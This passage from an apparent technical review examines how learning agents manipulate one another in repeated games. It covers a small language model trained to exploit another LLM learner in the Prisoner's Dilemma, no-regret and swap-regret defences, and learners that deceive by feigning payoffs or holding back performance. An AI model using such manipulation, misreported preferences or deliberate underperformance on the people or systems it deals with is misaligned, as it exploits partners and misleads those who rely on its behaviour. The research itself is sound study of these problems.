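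The learner's 0.10 is below its fallback payoff of 1, so this is exploitation and worse for the learner than extortion. With the payoffs in this experiment (4, 3, 1 and 0), an extortioner can earn at most 11/3, or about 3.67. The same limit applies to any fixed strategy against a learner that finds its best reply, because that learner always gets at least 1. The shaper earned 3.96, and the extra gain must have come from the way the learner learned, so the result fails the manipulation test as well as the fallback test. Some learning rules have regret guarantees that limit such gains, but ordinary PPO has no such guarantee.

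It is less clear why the learner kept cooperating. It may have stopped experimenting, like A2 in the room with the lever. The test games also used frozen policies, so the 0.10 is the learner's payoff after training. Its average during training must have been higher, given how often the shaper cooperated at the start. The learner might also have recovered if it had kept learning against a fixed shaper.

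In Chicken, pairs of naive learners also ended with one learner swerving, but which one was random, so each averaged 2.00 across runs. The shaper refused to swerve from early in training, so it always got the outcome it preferred.

In Matching Pennies, play converged to the two outcomes that favoured the shaper, with the coins matching on heads about half the time and on tails the other half. The learner must therefore have varied its move in a way the shaper could anticipate.

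### How robust the exploitation was

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper had an advantage simply because its prompt contained more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. This made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 against 1.38, but the pair had started out with that player often going straight while the other swerved. When the researchers changed the labels for the other player's moves, which also changed its starting behaviour, the better-informed player earned 1.00 against 3.00. Extra information was therefore not enough, and the shaper's training had to extend across several of the learner's updates.

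Starting out less cooperative gave the learner almost no protection. Learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points a round, respectively. The shaper cooperated for longer with the initially less cooperative learners before exploiting them.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When it presented the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the learner 0.53. The shaper still exploited the learner and still earned less than the 3.67 ceiling. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, the shaper averaged 3.99 and the learner 0.02.

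### When the same method helps the learner

In the Stag Hunt, the shaper had no reason to exploit the learner, because its highest payoff came from both players hunting stag. Every run with a shaper reached that outcome.

The altered Prisoner's Dilemma is a more informative comparison because the researchers changed only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6, and kept the learner's payoffs the same as in the ordinary game. Defecting was still the learner's better move in any single round, and two naive learners still ended in mutual defection. With ShapeLLM, all runs reached mutual cooperation, and the learner earned 2.86 instead of 0.10.

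The learner used the same method and saw the same payoffs in its prompt in both games. Changing only the shaper's objective raised the learner's payoff from far below its fallback to almost three times the fallback. The exploitative shaper cooperated often early in training, so a learner that judged its partner by those rounds would have had little warning.

A well-meant objective can also fail to produce mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In a single round, the shaper then does better by cooperating whatever the learner does, but the learner still does better by defecting. At that equilibrium, the learner gets 4 and the shaper's original payoff is 0, a total of 4 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

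These results come from one small language model in games with two players and two moves. The models could reply only with fixed tokens, so they could not negotiate, make threats or explain themselves. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and learners, partly because the original settings gave unstable results. Someone trying to exploit a deployed agent might not be able to tune an attack this way. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape.

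### Shaping without seeing the learner's policy

Small reinforcement learners provide further evidence that a shaper can do this with little information. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained an agent called DUOS. DUOS learns a rule for changing its policy after each match, rather than one way to play. The rule uses the agent's own payoff table and what happened in its matches, including the other player's moves. After training, the rule stays fixed and never receives the other player's parameters, policy or rewards.

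The researchers paired DUOS with a naive learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players started with random policies and cooperated about half the time. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. These rates imply that the learner was earning about 0.6 points a round, well below the 1 point from mutual defection, while DUOS earned about 4.4.

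Lee and colleagues then tested whether DUOS's final policy could have produced this result alone. They replayed the matches with DUOS using that policy from the first match, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore had to change its play over time to get the learner to cooperate. This is direct evidence of the kind of gain that the manipulation test is meant to detect. The evidence from ShapeLLM is less direct because it depends on comparing a score with a theoretical ceiling.

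DUOS did not shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many states for the rule to adjust DUOS's behaviour in each one, so the researchers let the rule only scale ordinary learning updates. The rule left the updates almost unchanged, and DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner. Two other shapers in the same tournament, M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER, did better in this game and earned more than DUOS in matches against it.

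## Learning rules that a strategic partner cannot manipulate

DUOS got its partner to cooperate only by changing its own play over time, and the shaper in ShapeLLM earned more than any fixed strategy can earn from a learner that finds its best reply. Some learning rules prevent such gains in the long run by limiting the learner's regret. Regret depends only on the learner's own rewards, so the learner doesn't need to know what the shaper wants. But the same rules can stop a learner from cooperating with a partner that would have reciprocated.

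### External and swap regret

Suppose that in round $t$ the shaper plays $a_t$ and the learner plays $b_t$, and that $u(a,b)$ is the learner's own reward. After $T$ rounds, the learner's external regret per round is

$$\frac1T\Big[\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

This is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action against the same moves. For swap regret, the comparison is with a rule $f$ that gives each action a fixed substitute:

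$$\frac1T\Big[\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,f(b_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

One such rule replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. It can be larger, as in this four-round record of a learner with three actions:

| Rounds | Left would pay | Mid would pay | Right would pay | Learner played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 each | −1 each | 0 each | Left |
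| 3 and 4 | −1 each | 1 each | 0 each | Right |
| Total | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single action, played in every round, would have earned more than the learner's total of 0, so its external regret is zero. But Mid would have earned 1 in each round in which the learner played Right. Replacing Right with Mid adds 2 points over four rounds, so the swap regret is 0.5 a round.

A learning rule has no external regret (theorists usually say "no regret") if its external regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the shaper does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several such rules. One of them, exponential weights, keeps a running total of the payoff each action would have given and makes an action more likely as its total grows. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round over $T$ rounds is at most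 $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, or about 0.02 for three actions and 10,000 rounds. The rule has to randomise because an opponent who could predict the learner's choices could give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1 in each round.

A learner with no external regret passes the fallback test in the long run, because its best single action against the shaper's actual moves always does at least as well as the payoff the learner could have guaranteed. A2, in the room with the lever, averaged between −1 and 0 when it could have had 0 by staying put, so its learning rule did not remove its regret. No-regret rules for learners that see only the payoff of their chosen action keep trying every action occasionally, so with such a rule A2 would have discovered that staying had become the better choice.

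The learner in ShapeLLM's Prisoner's Dilemma had far more regret. It earned an average of 0.10 a round in the test games, while defecting every time against the same moves would have earned at least 1, which implies an external regret of roughly 0.9 a round. The researchers did not report this figure, which is estimated from the average payoffs after training.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

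The shaper's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to one fixed strategy, to which the learner best-responds. In the theorems that follow, a fixed strategy plays each action with the same probability in every round, regardless of what the learner has done. An extortioner's strategy isn't fixed in this sense because it reacts to the last round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a shaper can earn almost its Stackelberg value from any learner with no external regret. It only has to repeat a strategy very close to its best commitment, and the learner learns to best-respond. They then asked whether a shaper could earn more by varying its play.

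A shaper can manipulate a learner that is mean-based, meaning that it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based. The game below is Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 in place of a very small positive number. The shaper's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
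|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Shaper plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper does well only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. With a fixed strategy, it can't get this outcome often enough to average more than 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the shaper −2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

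Now suppose the shaper plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

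In the first phase, the shaper's play gives Mid large losses. When the shaper switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best action, but making up its earlier losses takes 500 rounds. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right, and Mid catches up just as the game ends.

The shaper gets 0.9 a round, and this approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks. The learner's external regret is zero because its total of 0 equals that of the best single action. Its swap regret is 0.45 a round because Mid would have yielded 1 in each of the last 450 rounds. The shaper doesn't need to know which mean-based rule the learner uses, because the same two phases work against all of them.

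The learner fails the manipulation test here but passes the fallback test, because it earned 0, the amount it can guarantee itself by always playing Right. It would also have earned 0 if the shaper had committed to its best fixed strategy, so the manipulation helped the shaper without hurting the learner. In other games, manipulation does hurt the learner. Hartline describes a 2018 result in which a seller facing a mean-based buyer could extract the entire value of the goods, more than it could earn with the best fixed price.

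### What swap regret guarantees

A learner with no swap regret would not have stayed with Right. Such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it plays that action. When it switches to Right, the record for Right is empty. The shaper is playing Bottom, so the record immediately shows that Mid would give a higher payoff, and Mid's earlier losses don't affect the comparison.

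Deng and colleagues proved that a shaper can't, in the long run, earn more than its Stackelberg value per round from a learner with no swap regret. The proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner plays $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the shaper's average mix of moves in those rounds. If the learner has no swap regret, $b$ must be close to a best reply to $\alpha^b$, because otherwise the learner would gain by replacing $b$. The shaper could have produced almost the same outcome by committing to $\alpha^b$, so it can't have earned much more than its Stackelberg value $V$ in that group of rounds. Hartline writes the result for all the groups together as

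$$\sum_b \beta_b\, U(\alpha^b,b)\;\le\; V + C\,r,$$

where $U$ is the shaper's payoff, $r$ is the learner's swap regret per round and $C$ is a constant that depends on the game. As $r$ shrinks to zero, so does the shaper's advantage.

The converse also holds. According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), a rule with no external regret is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. Suppose a rule has no external regret, but some sequence of moves leaves it with lasting swap regret. Imagine a shaper whose payoff in each round is whatever the learner would have gained by making the swap. If this shaper plays a fixed strategy, the learner comes to best-respond and has nothing to gain from swapping, so the shaper earns about 0. If it plays the sequence that leaves swap regret, it earns that regret. The rule is therefore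 manipulable by at least one possible shaper, and a learner that doesn't know its shaper's goals can't rule that one out.

Any rule with no external regret can be turned into one with no swap regret. Hartline describes a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that runs one copy of the original rule for each action. The copy for Right learns which action to play in the rounds when the learner would play Right. Each copy recommends a probability for each action. The learner finds a mix of actions that stays the same if it picks a copy with the probability the mix gives that copy's action, then follows the copy's recommendation. It then gives each copy the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by the probability of that copy's own action. With exponential weights, a refined version limits swap regret per round to $2\sqrt{(k\ln k)/T}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $T$ the number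 of rounds. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.036, compared with 0.021 for external regret.

Learners with only two actions don't need the construction. Besides switching to a single action, their only swap is to exchange the two, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. If neither of those gains is positive, the gain from the exchange can't be either. Any rule with no external regret would therefore have been non-manipulable in ShapeLLM's two-move games. In Matching Pennies, it would have held the shaper's payoff to about 0 instead of 0.99.

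### Persuading a learner

The same guarantee can protect a receiver of messages. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a sender that cannot commit to a policy and a receiver that learns from experience how to respond to each message. In each round, the receiver chooses its response to every possible message before the sender chooses how its messages will depend on the state. A sender that knows the learning rule can therefore adapt to the receiver's current responses.

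Their benchmark, $U^*$, is what the sender would earn if it could commit and the receiver best-responded, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. They found that:

- Against a receiver with no external regret for each message, a sender can come close to $U^*$ by repeating one policy. It has to know a bound on the receiver's regret but not the learning rule.
- Against a receiver with no swap regret for each message, no sender can do better than $U^*$ in the long run, even if it knows the rule and varies its policy.
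- Against a mean-based receiver, a sender can sometimes do significantly better than $U^*$.

For the prosecutor who wants convictions, $U^*$ is the 60% conviction rate of his best investigation. He can get close to that rate with a learning judge even if he can't commit, because he can show her over many cases that his reports carry some information. The judge has only two actions, so a separate no-regret rule for each kind of report is enough to stop him from getting more. But she still gains almost nothing from his reports.

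The receiver's remaining regret can hurt the sender more than it helps. If the receiver's swap regret is $\delta$ per round, the sender can exceed $U^*$ by at most an amount proportional to $\delta$, but may fall short by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. Lin and Chen explain that the receiver can make mistakes in a fraction $\sqrt\delta$ of the rounds and lose about $\sqrt\delta$ each time. Its average loss is then only $\delta$, but each mistake might reduce the sender's utility by a full point. If $\delta$ is 0.01, ignoring constants, the sender might gain 0.01 or lose 0.1.

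The receiver also needs enough experience with every message. In the construction that Lin and Chen use, the bound on swap regret per round grows with the square root of the number of possible messages. If the sender has 100 times as many possible messages, the receiver needs 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

### Where the guarantee is weak

The protection can take a very long time to take effect. In a game from Hartline, the shaper earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner that best-responds to Up plays Right. But a learner loses so little by playing Left that it may take a long time to stop. If its swap regret is still 0.005 a round, the shaper can earn 0.5 a round.

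To bring the shaper's possible gain below 0.1, the learner must reduce its swap regret to 0.001. Under the bound for payoffs between 0 and 1, this takes about 5.5 million rounds. The learner loses almost nothing during those rounds, so the delay matters mainly to someone who wants to limit the shaper's gain.

The guarantee is also weaker when the learner has private information, as a bidder in an auction does when only it knows what the goods are worth to it. Lin and Chen's upper limit can then fail, although it still holds if only the sender has private information. Another difficulty is that swap regret has no single obvious definition in games with several moves in sequence, such as poker or bargaining. A plan in such a game covers every situation, and a learner's choices may be consistent with more than one mixture of plans. For example, a learner that makes two yes-or-no decisions and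 says yes to each half the time might be mixing "yes to both" with "no to both", or "yes then no" with "no then yes". A swap rule could treat these two mixtures differently.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines profile swap regret. It breaks the average joint play down into situations in which the two players act independently, and measures how much the learner would have gained by best-responding in each. If several breakdowns are possible, it uses the one that gives the least regret. The paper proves that in these larger games, a learner that sees the shaper's actions is non-manipulable exactly when it has no profile swap regret. A learner that sees only the payoff each of its own actions would have given must meet a different condition.

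Efficient learning rules can guarantee low profile swap regret, but computing that regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably does not exist. A developer could therefore install a protective rule and still be unable to check, from the record alone, how well it had worked.

### Several learners at once

A shaper can also manipulate several learners jointly even when each has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example in which two learners and a shaper each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the shaper's number, and the shaper earns 1 when the learners choose different numbers. Both learners use the same version of Blum and Mansour's construction and see the same moves, so they always assign the same probabilities to 0 and 1, but they draw their actions separately.

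If the shaper alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds and disagree about half the time. If it uses a fixed strategy, they disagree less, because even fair coin flips produce uneven counts of 0s and 1s, and both learners then lean towards the same number. Alternating therefore earns the shaper more than any fixed strategy. The proof establishes only a tiny advantage, around 0.00001 a round, but this advantage does not disappear as the game continues.

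Collina and colleagues also give rules that protect several learners jointly. The learners don't need to know what the shaper wants, but each must know the others' payoffs and follow the same procedure, which involves computing a Nash equilibrium in every round. If a learner detects that another has stopped following the procedure, it switches permanently to a rule that only keeps its own swap regret low.

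The heavy computation seems unavoidable, because fast rules with joint protection in all games would provably also provide a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The learners could avoid the problem by sharing a private source of randomness, since they could then act as a single player. Competing firms may not trust each other enough to do that, and regulators often restrict the information the firms can share.

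A group of learners can be harder for the shaper to manipulate than a single learner. Against one learner with no external regret, the shaper can guarantee itself its Stackelberg value, but *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two such learners in which the shaper earns less.

### What a manipulator has to know and compute

A learner without a protective rule may still be hard to manipulate if the shaper doesn't know its payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method such a shaper uses, some learner with no external regret will keep the shaper below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. A learner can thus hide its preferences and still have no regret in the long run.

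This offers little protection to a learner that uses a familiar rule and doesn't try to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues show that a shaper needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of the learner's payoffs, if it can get one within a small enough share of the rounds. It can then commit to a strategy that leaves some margin for error. They give working methods for a learner with two actions whose every update improves its payoff, and for a learner that follows a common gradient-based rule with known settings.

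Protecting a learner against manipulation can make it easier for a shaper to work out how the learner responds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which a shaper can find its best commitment fairly quickly against any learner with no swap regret, but needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions against mean-based learners. This is probably because a mean-based learner reacts to a new strategy only after recent payoffs outweigh the totals from earlier rounds, so each experiment takes longer than the last.

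Planning the best manipulation is also hard. Against a mean-based learner, the shaper has to steer the running totals of all the learner's actions, and Deng and colleagues left open how to do this optimally. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff in every game. This holds even if the shaper knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. The result is about the worst case and relies on specially built games that grow with the number of rounds. A shaper can still find a profitable plan in a small game, as in the example with Top and Bottom, which needed only one change of move.

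### Bad bargains and worthless points

A non-manipulable rule doesn't protect the learner from a fixed strategy that is bad for it. If a shaper commits to going straight in Chicken, a learner with no swap regret will learn to swerve. The learner has no regret because swerving is its best reply, and the rule passes the manipulation test because the shaper gets only its Stackelberg value.

The guarantee also does not help if the learner counts a shaper's worthless bonuses when it measures regret. To pass the fallback test, the learner must have low regret measured in its own reward.

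### When protection costs cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner with no external regret ends up defecting, even if its partner would have rewarded it for continuing to cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns at least 1 point less than defecting against the same move. A learner that cooperates in 30% of rounds therefore has an external regret of at least 0.3 a round.

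External regret does not count that reward because it holds the partner's moves fixed. The table shows the effect over 100 rounds against a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating. The last column gives policy regret, which Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed in 2012 to account for the partner's reactions.

| Learner's strategy | Average payoff | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
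|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.04 | 0 | 1.96 |

A no-regret rule would have protected ShapeLLM's learner from exploitation. But in the version of the game where its shaper wanted mutual cooperation, the same rule would have earned the learner about 1 per round instead of 2.86. By the standard of external regret, the learner earning 2.86 is still the one making a mistake. The same is true for swap regret, since this game has only two actions.

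Whether this is a fault depends on whose interests count. Hartline discusses sellers that use algorithms to set prices. When two sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. He notes that no-regret rules lead to the competitive outcome of a single round, while other algorithms can learn tit-for-tat and sustain high prices. A regulator might therefore want sellers to use no-regret rules, even though a learner hoping to cooperate should avoid them.

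Policy regret compares the learner's earnings with what a single action would have earned if the partner had reacted to it throughout:

$$\frac1T\Big[\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(a_t(b,\dots,b),\,b\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t(b,\dots,b)$ is the move the partner would have made in round $t$ if the learner had always played $b$. Against tit-for-tat, a learner with low policy regret has to earn close to 3 a round, so it must cooperate almost all the time.

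However, Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every partner with unlimited memory. One such partner might cooperate forever if the learner's first move is to cooperate and defect forever otherwise, while another does the reverse. The learner has to make its first move before it can tell them apart, and it can't undo a wrong choice. The guarantee is possible if the partner reacts only to a limited number of recent moves, because the learner can repeat an action long enough to see the full reaction before judging it. This guarantee doesn't cover a shaper like DUOS, which keeps adjusting its play to the whole history of its matches.

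It includes extortioners, because they react only to the last round. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, a learner with low policy regret must earn at least about 1.91 a round, which is what it would get by always cooperating. A learner with low external regret defects instead, so both players earn only 1 a round. The learner with low policy regret can therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat, but it also gives in to extortion. Low external regret protects a learner from extortion but prevents it from cooperating with either partner.

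## How a learner can exploit its shaper

An extortioner shows its terms through its play and leaves the learner to find the best reply. A shaper that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't set terms so precisely. It has to find out from the learner's behaviour how much reward is enough to change that behaviour, so the learner can gain by acting as if it needs more reward than it does.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, only the shaper can pay. The learner loses 1 point by cooperating and the shaper gains 2, so any payment between 1 and 2 benefits both, but the shaper prefers a smaller payment and the learner a larger one. A payment of 1.1 leaves the shaper 0.9 better off and the learner 0.1 better off, while a payment of 1.9 reverses those gains. An LIO agent looks for the smallest payment that works, so the learner can raise that payment to 1.9 by refusing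 anything less.

While it holds out, the learner gives up the 0.1 a round that it could have had immediately. Suppose the shaper gives in after $n$ rounds, and the learner gets 1.9 a round from then on. The learner is better off holding out if $0.9\,\gamma^n > 0.1$, where $\gamma$ is its discount factor. The longest worthwhile wait is 218 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 rounds with 0.9.

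A naive learner can't hold out for a higher payment, because any payment above 1 moves its policy towards cooperation. Its developers could make it do so by subtracting 0.9 from its training reward whenever it cooperates. Its updates would then favour cooperation only at payments above 1.9, and a shaper that studied those updates would conclude that the learner loses 1.9 by cooperating.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes the same tactic in online advertising, where a seller repeatedly offers space to one advertiser and learns from the advertiser's decisions what price to charge. Suppose the space is worth 0.8 to the advertiser, but it rejects every price above 0.1. A seller using a no-regret rule will learn to charge about 0.1, and the lower its regret, the faster it will learn this.

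The seller's external regret is small because 0.1 was the best price against those rejections. A rule with no swap regret wouldn't help either, because it only limits the buyer to its Stackelberg value, which is almost the full value of the space since the buyer can commit to rejecting high prices. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

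### Pretending to have other payoffs

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study a shaper that wants to commit to its best strategy and learns the other player's payoffs by watching its responses. In their example, the shaper's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
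| Shaper plays Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

Right gives the learner a fallback payoff of 0.1 whatever the shaper does. If the shaper plays Top with probability $x$, Left gives the learner $1-x$. An honest learner plays Left as long as $x$ is at most 0.9. The shaper therefore plays Top 90% of the time and earns 0.9, while the learner gets 0.1.

Now suppose the learner exaggerates its fallback payoff and acts as if Right were worth 0.99. It switches to Right whenever the shaper plays Top more than 1% of the time, so the shaper learns to play Top only 1% of the time. The learner then plays Left and gets 0.99, while the shaper gets 0.01.

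The shaper's guaranteed payoff limits such deception. Birmpas and colleagues show that when the shaper sees only the learner's responses, a deceptive learner can bring about any outcome that gives the shaper at least as much as it could guarantee itself however the learner responded. In the payment game, the shaper can guarantee itself −2 by defecting and paying nothing, so the price can't go above 2. They also give a fast method for computing the most profitable false payoffs, but the learner has to know the shaper's payoffs to use it.

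In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the learner can imitate only certain other types of player, and the shaper can plan for this. For example, suppose the shaper is a ranger who chooses how often to patrol each of two areas, and the learner is a poacher who then attacks one of them. The ranger gets 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching the poacher in area 2, and −1 for missing the poacher. The poacher gets −1 if caught. A successful attack gives a type A poacher 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, and gives a type B poacher 1 in either area. The two types are equally likely.

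Against an honest type A poacher, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 and the ranger 0.5. Against type B, the ranger splits its time evenly. If a type A poacher responds to patrols as type B would, the ranger learns to split its time evenly, and the poacher averages 1 while the ranger averages 0.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against apparent type B poachers. A real type B then attacks area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only about 0.005. A type A poacher that kept imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, where it would average about −1/3, so it does better by being honest. The ranger averages almost 0.25 across the two types, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception.

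This defence requires the ranger to know which types are possible and how common they are, and the imitator to keep behaving like the type it imitates. When there are many possible types, even approximating the best defence reasonably well is computationally hard, according to Gan and colleagues. The problem becomes easy if there are only a few types, or if the shaper can randomise over whole plans and considers only plans that make honesty the learner's best choice.

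Deception can also help the shaper. If the Prisoner's Dilemma above is played without payments, an honest learner always defects and both players get −2. Gan and colleagues suggest that the learner act as if mutual cooperation were worth 1 to it instead of −1. The shaper can then commit to cooperating, the learner cooperates too, and both get −1.

That works if the shaper has to commit to a single move. If it could randomise, it would cooperate only half the time, just enough to make the pretended learner cooperate. The real learner would then average −2 and gain nothing. A learner that acted as if mutual cooperation were worth only 0.01 would do better, because the shaper would have to cooperate 99% of the time to keep it cooperating. Both would then average about −1.

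### Giving one's own agent false preferences

A person who delegates decisions to a learning agent can deceive others by giving that agent false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers users who enter their preferences into agents, such as programs that bid for advertising space. The agents then play a game repeatedly, each with a no-regret rule. Although each agent does well by the preferences it was given, a user may gain by entering false ones, because they change how the user's agent plays and the other agent adapts to that play.

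Kolumbus and Nisan analysed three classes of games. The table shows one user's true payoff in an example from each class.

| Game | Both users honest | Only this user misreports | Both misreport, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user has a move that is always better | 2 | up to 3.5 | about 3 |
| Two firms choose how much to produce | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| A variant of Matching Pennies | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

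In the first game, the user always does better with the bottom row than the top row, so if the user reports honestly, the agent learns to play only the bottom row. If the user overstates the value of one outcome in the top row, the agent sometimes plays that row too. The other agent responds by choosing the column that the user prefers. The other user also has reason to misreport, and both users then end up better off than if they had been honest.

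Two firms each have a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. The misreporting firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32, while the rival's falls to 1/64 (a figure calculated from the model). Once both firms misreport, each produces too much and earns only 1/50, less than the 1/36 each would earn if both were honest. In the Matching Pennies variant, the users' lies offset each other, and both get the same payoffs as if they had been honest.

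False preferences work here as a commitment. The 3.5 in the first game and the 1/32 in the second are the user's Stackelberg values, although neither user chooses any moves directly. The result would be the same even if the other agent used a rule with no swap regret. A learner's principal can therefore take the first-mover advantage from a shaper that adapts, even if the learner itself does not model the interaction as bargaining.

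### Holding back good performance

The learner may also hide its ability by doing less than it could. If an agent performs well today, the principal demands more or pays less tomorrow, so the agent holds back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies it in central planning, where a firm knows more than the planner about how much it can produce.

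Suppose a shaper wants a learner to do a job in each of two rounds. The job is worth 2 points to the shaper and costs the learner either 1 or 1.8, but the shaper doesn't know which. In the first round, the shaper offers 1.5, hoping that only a low-cost learner will accept. A low-cost learner that accepts earns 0.5, but the shaper then knows its cost and offers barely more than 1 in the second round. If the learner refuses, the shaper takes it for a high-cost learner and offers 1.8 in the second round, which earns the learner 0.8. A low-cost learner therefore does better to refuse the first offer.

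To get a low-cost learner to accept in the first round, the shaper would have to offer 1.8, but then a high-cost learner could accept too, and the shaper would learn nothing. (This assumes that the learner values both rounds equally. If it discounted the second round, a slightly lower offer would tell the types apart.)

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a principal who revises an agent's incentives after seeing its performance in the first of two periods. The agent knows its ability, but the principal sees only the combined result of ability and effort. No first-period scheme leads agents of every ability to reveal themselves by performing differently, and many choose the same performance instead. Laffont and Tirole also prove that this effect remains large even when the principal is only slightly uncertain about the agent's ability.

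This problem arises because the shaper can't commit to ignoring what it learns. If it could commit to offering 1.5 in both rounds, a low-cost learner would accept both times. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) describes a dispute among economists that involved a similar point. Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that strong incentives could overcome the ratchet effect, and Robert Gibbons showed a year later that this argument assumed long-term commitment without saying so.

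### Learning what moves an honest learner

A shaper can do well if the learner doesn't try to mislead it. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a principal that offers an agent payments for its actions and sees which action the agent chooses, but never sees the agent's rewards. The agent doesn't know its average rewards at first and learns them by trying the actions.

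The principal infers the agent's rewards from its choices. If A2 pulls the lever when offered 1.3 points but stays put when offered 0.8, its own reward for pulling is probably between 0.8 and 1.3 points lower than its reward for staying put. From many such comparisons, the principal finds the rewards that best explain the choices, allowing for some mistakes. It can learn only the differences between rewards, because adding the same amount to every action would leave the agent's choices unchanged. In some rounds the principal offers random payments to learn more. In the others it offers the smallest payment it thinks will produce the action it wants, plus a safety margin that shrinks over time.

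The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm the agent uses, provided that, after an initial period, the agent's chance of a wrong choice in round $t$ falls at least about as fast as $1/\sqrt t$. The principal's total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with a principal that knew all the average rewards, then grows at most roughly as $T^{11/12}$. Its average loss per round goes to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring smaller factors, halving the guaranteed limit on that loss takes 4,096 times as many rounds. In simulated energy contracts with 5 or 10 actions and up to 40,000 rounds, the principal's estimates and payments moved towards the correct values.

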